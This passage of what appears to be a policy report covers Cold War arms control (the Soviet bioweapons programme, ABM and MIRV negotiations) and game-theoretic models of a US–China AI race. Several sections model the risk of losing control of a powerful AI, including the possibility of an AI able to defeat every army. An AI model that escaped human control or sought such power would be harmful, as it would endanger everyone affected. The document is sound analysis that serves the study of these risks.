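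In 1979 anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, in what Wampler calls the deadliest accident of any biological weapons programme in the Cold War. Western governments learned far more about the Soviet programme in late October 1989, when the head of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years.

The Soviet violation continued after the United States and Britain learned of it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. In 1992, under American pressure, his successor Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Russia agreed that September to let the United States and Britain visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators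 stalled until talks on the visits collapsed in 1996. Russia withdrew the admission under Vladimir Putin, and the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders as of 2016.

### What Soviet planners made of American restraint

Russia still keeps the documents on the original decision secret, and the scientists who later talked to researchers had lacked the clearance to know how their leaders reached it. Any account of Soviet motives is therefore partly a reconstruction.

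In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, played a large part. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is not certain that the remark is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov cared more about funding and influence than about germ warfare.

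General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was its advocate on the military side. Some officers thought the programme had failed and saw no need for biological weapons when Soviet nuclear forces were growing. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case, since the Americans had also found the weapons useless. Smirnov probably countered that the Americans were lying and had moved their work into companies and universities.

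Many Soviet officials seem to have believed this, or at least repeated it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. He would have been hard to satisfy, because showing him an empty building could not prove that no other was in use. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth but did not necessarily pass it on.

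The United States had also undermined its own message. The FBI and the US Army were using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they had him report that a secret American offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year, roughly when Soviet leaders were making their decision. The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Senate investigators exposed the stock in 1975, too late to have influenced the Soviet decision, but the exposure gave anyone who still distrusted the Americans good reason to continue.

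Historians of the programme have wavered on how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote in a history that the deception "may have led" to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These claims are compatible, because a false report could have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the whole. Leitenberg also found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

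Less evidence supports the idea that American restraint tempted the Soviet Union to cheat. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, which include the scientists' claim that the Soviet Union had to match similar American work but not the opportunity created by American disarmament. The longer record also suggests that Soviet leaders did not base their decisions on American policy. They started the programme when no other country had one, kept it going while the United States had one, and expanded it after the United States stopped. Disbelief probably contributed, because it gave Smirnov an answer to his critics, but the programme had strong backers with their own reasons for supporting it.

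### Testing the two lessons

This history suggests that a leader should not rely on an uninspected promise for its security. That is a safer conclusion than another that people draw, that restraint without inspection invites cheating. The lack of inspectors certainly helped the Soviet Union cheat. Another of Zilinskas's six factors was the high probability that the programme would stay secret, so a serious risk of exposure might have changed some minds. But inspectors would have had a difficult job, since a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons (AI data centres pose a similar problem). Moscow had offered only self-policing in 1969, and in the 1990s it kept inspectors out even after agreeing to let them in. If negotiators had demanded inspection in 1971, there would probably have been no treaty and the Soviet programme would have gone ahead anyway.

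Nixon's advisers had not relied on one, which is the basis for the opposite lesson, that the leader lost little although its rival cheated. Suppose that giving up a weapon costs the leader *m*, the security that the weapon adds to what its other forces already provide. Suppose also that the leader gains *B* if other states follow its example, and that the chance of this is *q*. Then it should give the weapon up if

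$$qB > m$$

Suppose *B* is 10. If *m* is 0.5, a chance of just over 5 per cent that others will follow is enough. If *m* is 8, the leader needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, and if *m* is above 10, it should refuse even if it is certain. Nixon's officials put *m* close to zero. The Joint Chiefs in 1949 thought *m* was very large for the hydrogen bomb, so giving up the weapon first looked reckless to them. A leader loses little by giving up a weapon that adds little to its security. Nixon's example therefore offers little reassurance to a leader that expects AI to give it, or its rival, a decisive strategic advantage.

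America's allies might have suffered losses that the United States itself avoided. According to Leitenberg, the aircraft meant to deliver Soviet biological weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were China and NATO's forces and bases in and around Europe. American nuclear weapons protected the European allies too, but only if Soviet leaders believed that the United States would use them in response to an epidemic in an allied country.

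The value of *m* can also change after the leader decides. Nixon's officials judged biological weapons as they were in 1969, when nobody could control them well. The Soviet programme aimed to make them more useful, largely by following lines of research visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet weapons designers also apparently copied technical details that the US Defense Department had carelessly published. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but the stockpile still contained no genetically modified germs.

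## Missile defences and multiple warheads, 1969–2002: one limited, one left free

In November 1969 American and Soviet diplomats met in Helsinki to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Both countries were developing two new technologies. The anti-ballistic missile (ABM) was an interceptor meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements, which ruled out almost all missile defence but did not limit MIRVs, in which the United States was then several years ahead. By the end of the decade, many American officials feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy their land-based missiles.

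### How each technology could reward a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If each side had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, a shield that could stop 100 warheads would do little against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the rival's missiles on the ground, the shield might stop the remaining 100. So even a purely protective shield could alarm a rival, as in the security dilemma.

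MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, would give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. An attacker would aim two warheads at each underground silo in case one failed or missed. If each side had 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, the attacker could attack only 500 silos, and would then have no missiles left while its victim still had 500. With ten warheads per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. The other side could do the same if it fired first.

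Missile defences also created a need for more warheads to get through them, which in turn created a need for more defences. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Henry Kissinger explained this to Congress in 1972. The American MIRV programme, which President Johnson authorised in 1965, was partly a hedge against Soviet missile defences.

### Why the United States gave up missile defence

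In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger wanted to build a missile defence system called Safeguard, with 12 planned sites, to protect missile silos and stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. That May, Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike.

Congress was less keen, and Safeguard survived in the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a tie. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed limiting each side to defending its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped it get money for Safeguard. Instead the Soviet delegation was interested, and Defense Secretary Laird worried about what Congress would do if it learned of their interest.

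CIA analysts thought Soviet planners had scaled back Moscow's defences after recognising that an attacker could overwhelm them. The United States gave up little by limiting its own defensive system, since Congress might never have paid for it and a determined enemy could probably have beaten it. In return, it reduced the pressure on both sides to build more missiles.

The treaty allowed each country two sites, one at its capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon phased out. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary of the terms, gives the limit as 100 launchers at a single site. The treaty banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

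Each side watched the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, rather than inspectors. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security, both promised not to interfere with these means or hide forbidden work from them, and a joint commission dealt with disputes. Satellites were suitable because a missile defence needs large radars and launch sites, which are hard to hide. Garwin and Sagdeev add that the treaty forbade everything it did not specifically permit. An analyst who spotted a launcher in the wrong place therefore did not have to work out what it was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had seen the same advantage in banning national atomic plants outright.

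### Why Nixon would not give up multiple warheads

In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned both ABMs and MIRVs. His agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at American silos, and thought the Soviet Union could fit eight on a missile by 1978. The forecast was close. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, counts more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 Soviet multiple-warhead missiles in 1978–79.

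Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet delegation. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) argues that Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore the superiority the United States was losing. They also wanted MIRVs because the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based ones, and adding warheads was much cheaper than adding missiles. Laird wrote in 1985 that, with Congress so hostile to defence spending, the United States had no other feasible response.

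The White House even acted to preserve a small Soviet missile defence so that it could keep its own multiple warheads. Laird's deputy, David Packard, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviet Union kept some missile defence. In 1971 Smith twice pressed for a complete ABM ban, which might have opened the way to a MIRV ban, and both times Nixon and Kissinger blocked him.

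The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new strategic weapons, so the administration had to propose some limit on MIRVs. In April 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but not production, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, with no inspections. Each offer suited the side that made it, because the United States had already flown MIRVs and could have stockpiled them under its own plan, while the Soviet Union needed tests to catch up. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the American offer to fail.

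Delay also made a ban harder to check. Satellites and radar could detect a flight test, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. The best time for a ban was therefore before either side had finished testing, and the United States finished in the summer of 1970. A test ban after that would have left the Americans with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union with none, so Moscow would accept only a ban that also covered production and deployment, which was much harder to verify.

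The terms offered to the United States got worse as its lead shrank. Kissinger, in *The Detente Dilemma*, recalled that Brezhnev offered the United States a small advantage in March 1974, but Kieninger reports that Brezhnev insisted on equal limits.

| Date | State of the two programmes | Proposed limit on MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1969 | Seven American tests on land-based missiles; no Soviet tests | Smith's complete ban, which Nixon would not let him offer |
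| April 1970 | American tests nearly finished; no Soviet tests | Two partial bans, each unacceptable to the other side |
| May 1973 | Americans deploying; Soviet tests about to start | A halt to Soviet tests on land-based missiles, which Brezhnev refused |
| March 1974 | Soviet tests under way | 1,100 American missiles to 1,000 Soviet, by Kissinger's account; he wanted a wider gap |
| November 1974 | Both deploying | 1,320 missiles each |

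Kissinger told a colleague in August 1973 that the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. He later wrote that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 1,000 missiles that Washington had thought intolerable in 1974.

### How long the lead lasted

The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began deploying them at the start of the 1970s. The Soviet Union started testing in the summer of 1973 and deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. The United States therefore led by about five years in testing and no more than four in deployment.

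In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was right about the total, but Soviet missiles were larger and more of them were on land. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year.

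American analysts then began to fear a "window of vulnerability". By the late 1970s they often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would still have had its submarines and bombers, which could destroy most of the Soviet economy. But critics argued that these could not hit Soviet silos, so a president would have to either do nothing or attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be attacked in return.

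Podvig later checked this fear against the papers of a Soviet defence official and found that the window had never existed. American intelligence believed that half the warheads on improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres.

That difference matters more than it may seem. As an illustration, suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it, and that half land within a distance *c*. Then the chance that at least one of two reliable warheads destroys the silo is

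$$1-\left(0.5^{(300/c)^2}\right)^2$$

If *c* is 250 metres, the chance of destroying a silo is 86 per cent. If it is 400 metres, the chance is 54 per cent, and the attacker can expect almost half the silos to survive. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. He also finds that the Soviet programme aimed mainly to ensure that enough missiles would survive for the Soviet Union to retaliate.

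The failure to limit MIRVs left American officials unable to rule out a disarming Soviet attack, and they responded with new missiles and eventually a new missile-defence programme. Critics were wrong to claim that the failure left the United States open to such an attack. A ban would have made the accuracy of Soviet missiles matter much less, because 1,400 single warheads, fired in pairs, could have attacked only 700 of the 1,000 main American silos.

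### Kissinger's regret, and whether a ban was possible

At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the analyst Michael Krepon finds the remark not entirely candid. He argues that everyone involved knew what would follow, and that Nixon and Kissinger accepted the risk. Smith's warnings in 1969 support Krepon's argument, although Kissinger may still have misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up.

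The Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that no one could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would not admit. They were largely right about missiles already in silos. But an outside advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought intelligence agencies could monitor a ban without inspectors. Krepon agrees that monitoring a test ban was feasible. The Chiefs' objection was therefore weak in 1969 but much stronger after the summer of 1970.

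William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABMs through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet side had not raised MIRVs in the first round of talks, and Podvig dates the start of work on its first MIRVed missile to 1969. Nixon never let Smith make the offer, so it is unknown whether Brezhnev would have stopped that work.

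### The length of a lead and the value of a limit

Suppose a weapon is worth *a* to the leader in each year that it alone has it. In each year after the follower gets it too, the leader is worse off by *b* than if neither had it. The lead lasts *L* years, and the leader looks *H* years ahead. A ban that both sides keep is then worth having if

$$b(H-L) > aL$$

Let *H* be 20 years. If the lead will last four years, the longest it lasted for deployed MIRVs, the leader should accept a ban unless a year alone with the weapon is worth more than four times the harm of a year in which both sides have it. The threshold falls to equal the harm of a shared year if the lead will last ten years, and to a quarter of that harm if it will last 16.

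A large lead usually means a large *a*, so the leader gives up most by accepting a limit when it is far ahead. The limit may still be well worth accepting if the follower will soon catch up. For missile defence, *a* was small because an attacker could overwhelm the shield, so the leader could accept a limit without knowing how long any lead would last. For MIRVs, *a* looked large, but *L*, the length of the lead, turned out to be short.

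The follower has to agree too, and it will not want a limit that keeps it behind. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze missile forces, which would have preserved American superiority, and Brezhnev likewise refused the one-sided test halt of 1973. A ban that leaves both sides with nothing is easier for a follower to accept, but it requires the leader to give up the most. If the leader waits, it gives up less under the ban, but the follower has less reason to agree.

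The hard part is estimating *L* in advance. China is only months behind in AI, so *L* would be very short if AI were like MIRVs. A leader that expects its lead to become a decisive strategic advantage would reason differently. It would set *L* equal to *H*, because it does not expect the follower ever to catch up, and the case for a limit based on the follower's future weapons would disappear. (The danger of losing control of the technology would remain.)

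### Leaving the ABM Treaty

By the 1990s the United States wanted the MIRV limit it had once avoided. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed that both countries eliminate all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which he called the most unstable part of their arsenals. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026) reproduces the proposal but considers his wider package of nuclear cuts naive. The 1993 START II treaty included such a ban. But Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on these missiles and would have had to build expensive replacements to keep up, according to Boese's *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (2002). Russia ratified the treaty only in 2000, on conditions that tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty.

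On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had no military equal. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) argued that the main danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states" that might acquire missiles, and that the treaty stopped the United States from building defences against them. He described Russia as a partner. In the formula's terms, he expected the American lead to last and saw little harm in anything Russia might do in response.

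Russia's first reaction seemed to prove him right. Russian officials had warned that American missile defences would start a new arms race. But in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake and said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could penetrate any defence. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II. Boese judged this mostly symbolic, since START II had never come into force and the two presidents had just signed a new treaty on warhead numbers. However, the new treaty did not ban MIRVs, so Russia could keep its old multiple-warhead missiles in service longer.

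The United States might have been able to build a limited defence without leaving the treaty. The Arms Control Association reported Putin as saying that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that American officials would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Russia had refused any amendment in the late 1990s, so this was a change, but the United States never found out what changes Putin would have accepted.

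In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and to the defences that followed. Cooper's *Russia's Invincible Weapons* lists a heavy missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear drone among them. Putin claimed that American defences might one day stop all of Russia's missiles, a much darker view than he had given in 2001.

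Malcolm Chalmers, in RUSI's *'Now you will listen'* (2018), called Putin's speech an election speech and pointed out that Russia could already overwhelm American defences. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* also argues that Putin was exaggerating the American threat for Russian voters. Both may be right about the speech but wrong to dismiss the link between American defences and Russia's new weapons. Russia's decision to build an underwater drone, which avoids missile defences altogether, is easier to explain if its planners worried about those defences. The heavy missile is weaker evidence, because Russia had to replace its ageing missiles anyway.

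## Models of an AI race and what they imply for the leader

Nixon never let his negotiators offer a full ban on multiple warheads without on-site inspections, so nobody knows how Brezhnev would have answered one. A leader in AI also has to guess how its rival would respond to restraint. To make such guesses more rigorous, researchers have built mathematical models to work out what each side should do, given its aims and beliefs. The models show what an American government would have to believe for racing or pausing to make sense, but they can't forecast what Beijing will do.

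### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first such model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety level 1 scores 0.2, and loses to a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.5, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

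A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it is. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/2*e*. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can do better by being more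 careful alone.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when *μ* is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Extra rivals raise it because a team that expects to win only one time in five less often bears the cost of its own carelessness. (There are exceptions. If teams know only their own strength and capability matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.)

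Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone can see everyone's capability. The leader's safety level then depends on its lead over the runner-up. It is *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety), where Δ is the gap in capability and *e* is the level of enmity. A leader that is 0.8 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) can take 80 per cent of the possible precautions. A leader that is level with its enemy takes none, because any precaution would make it worthwhile for the enemy to try to overtake. This is probably the best formal argument for having a large lead, because a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, but it gives no reason to keep racing once the lead is large enough for complete safety.

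### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

The higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_1-k_2)]}$$

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

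This changes how open knowledge of capabilities affects risk. In the worked case of two very hostile states, open knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, at which a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, openness is safer. Openness leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. When a small lead does little to secure a win, states gain little by cutting corners, so the first effect is stronger.

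Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what the work would require, and the United States spent heavily on it.

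The paper also describes a leader that raced because it thought it was behind. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right, but the missile case is a useful warning to a leader that relies on its rival's announcements.

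In neither model can a state hold back only for as long as it sees its rival doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this in a model of two companies that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Knowledge of a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when a state can use it only to race better. If the state can also use it to check that its rival is holding back, secrecy may be more dangerous than that knowledge.

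### A trust problem, if racing is dangerous enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from two premises that supporters of a race tend to accept: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

A rival that saw the United States nearing the goal would then have a strong reason to strike its data centres, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to force. Secrecy is little help, because the rival keeps pace if its spies can get into the American project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

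They also argue that only a very rapid jump in capability could produce such an advantage, because a slow rise would give others time to catch up or interfere. But a rapid jump leaves little time to develop ways to control the AI, and an AI that could defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people running it might have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

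If these dangers are large enough, no state wants to race while its rival holds back, so the race is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For their argument to work, a lone racer must get 2 and its rival 0, but their printed table swaps these two numbers. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

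The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous victory is. Suppose a state cares only about survival, so that domination by a rival is as bad as losing control of AI. Let *r* be the chance that a state which wins the race survives its own victory, and let each state win half the time if both race. Then it should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back too is greater than

$$\frac{r}{2-r}$$

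The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* fit an *r* of 0.2, so they describe a race that would usually destroy its winner. Yet elsewhere Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is 90 per cent sure it can control superintelligence. If *r* is 0.9, the required confidence rises from 11 per cent to 82 per cent. This is still a trust game, but good verification matters a great deal.

In that example, the United States sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. It therefore races, accepting a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20 per cent one. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

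The premises of these models are less secure than their logic. If AI advances spread gradually, nobody gets a decisive advantage. There is then no case for a desperate race and much less reason to expect the race to end in war, but ordinary competition for money and military power continues. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has no reason to go to war over it and little reason to sign a treaty about it. The officials who would control a superintelligence may not see the concentration of power in their own hands as a drawback.

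Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the exact line between the two games. Let *A* be the value of developing artificial general intelligence first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and *c* the danger that haste imposes on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

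$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and caution cuts a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 20 per cent, then haste is worth 3 to that country on average. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from the shared danger is less than 3, and a trust game if it is more.

The model assumes that a second hasty country adds no danger, so a leader in it never gains by being careful alone.

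Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between caution and haste until one of them succeeds. For caution to be stable, it must be worth more than haste in the rounds before the technology arrives, and the margin must be larger when arrival is more likely. Suppose that, when the technology arrives, haste is worth 2 more than caution to a country whose rival is careful, even after subtracting the danger. If the chance of arrival in each round is 10 per cent, caution must be worth about 0.2 more than haste in each earlier round. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must be worth 2 more.

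### When a leader would pause alone

Roussel and colleagues examine the case where the leader pauses and the follower does not, which the other static models mostly leave out. In their model, each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine which it should do.

- **The capability gap, Δ.** This is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 when the states are level.
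- **The winner's advantage, *W*.** A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, *C*.** Both states suffer it, whichever of them built the AI. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.
- **Uncertainty, *σ*.** The larger it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.

In the model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. The 15 per cent figure is the paper's own interpretation of expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

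Let *p* be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For the leader,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

and the follower's chance is the remainder. Let *b* = 0.15/*σ*, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. According to the paper's appendix, a state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}(1-e^{-b})(1-p)-1$$

It should pause against a rival that races if

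$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}(e^{b}-1)(1-p)-1$$

Roussel and colleagues call the case where *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 "informed enemies". With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states race or both pause. By the second formula, the leader should pause if *C* is at least 1.4, even if the follower races. By the first formula, the follower joins the pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, so if *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races.

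If the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader accepts this because the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 per cent, and its expected payoff is 0.51 rather than the 0.45 it would get by racing. The follower gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. A state that will probably lose the race risks little by gambling, because its own recklessness matters only if it wins.

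Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. They call the others Preemption, in which both states race; Trust, in which a joint race and a joint pause are both stable; and Safe Harmony, in which both pause. The formulas give these ranges of *C*:

| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
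| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A smaller prize (*W*) or more uncertainty (*σ*) favours restraint. When the states are level, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of 1.6. That threshold drops to 0.8 if *W* falls to 0.7, and doubling *σ* instead has almost the same effect. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 2.9.

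Subversion gives some support to unilateral restraint, since a leader may be better off pausing even if the follower exploits it. Pausing here means developing AI with full precautions and accepting a modest loss of speed, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium, and the leader still wins 62 per cent of the time. The case for pausing alone depends on precautions slowing the leader only slightly. If racing gave twice the speed advantage for the same risk, the leader in the example would pause alone only if *C* were about 12, not 1.4.

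Whether the leader gains by slowing down also depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small advantage slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. When the danger is high enough, a short slowdown is worth it even against a rival that never slows. But when safety research is very far behind, the leader in their model keeps racing and never waits for it.

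### Does a close race make states readier to stop?

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, draw the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race.

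The argument rests on risk aversion. If a state rates dominance at 10, today's balance of power at 7 and subjection at 0, it should prefer to cancel the race unless its chance of winning is above 70 per cent. Two evenly matched states would therefore both want to cancel, but a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would want to race. Goldstein and Salib add that AI may have "momentum", with each step ahead worth more than the one before. If so, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and a rival can match them.

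Armstrong and colleagues found that evenly matched rivals take no precautions, and Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are neck and neck. Goldstein and Salib disagree about parity mainly because they assume that the two states can choose a truce together and rely on it, whereas in the models each state makes its own choice and can't influence the other's.

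Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how both can be right. When the states are evenly matched and *C* is 1, each gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.28 if both race, so both would sign a truce. But a state that races while the other pauses gets 0.57, so neither would keep the truce without enforcement. When *C* is 2, each state keeps the truce if it expects the other to do so, and races otherwise.

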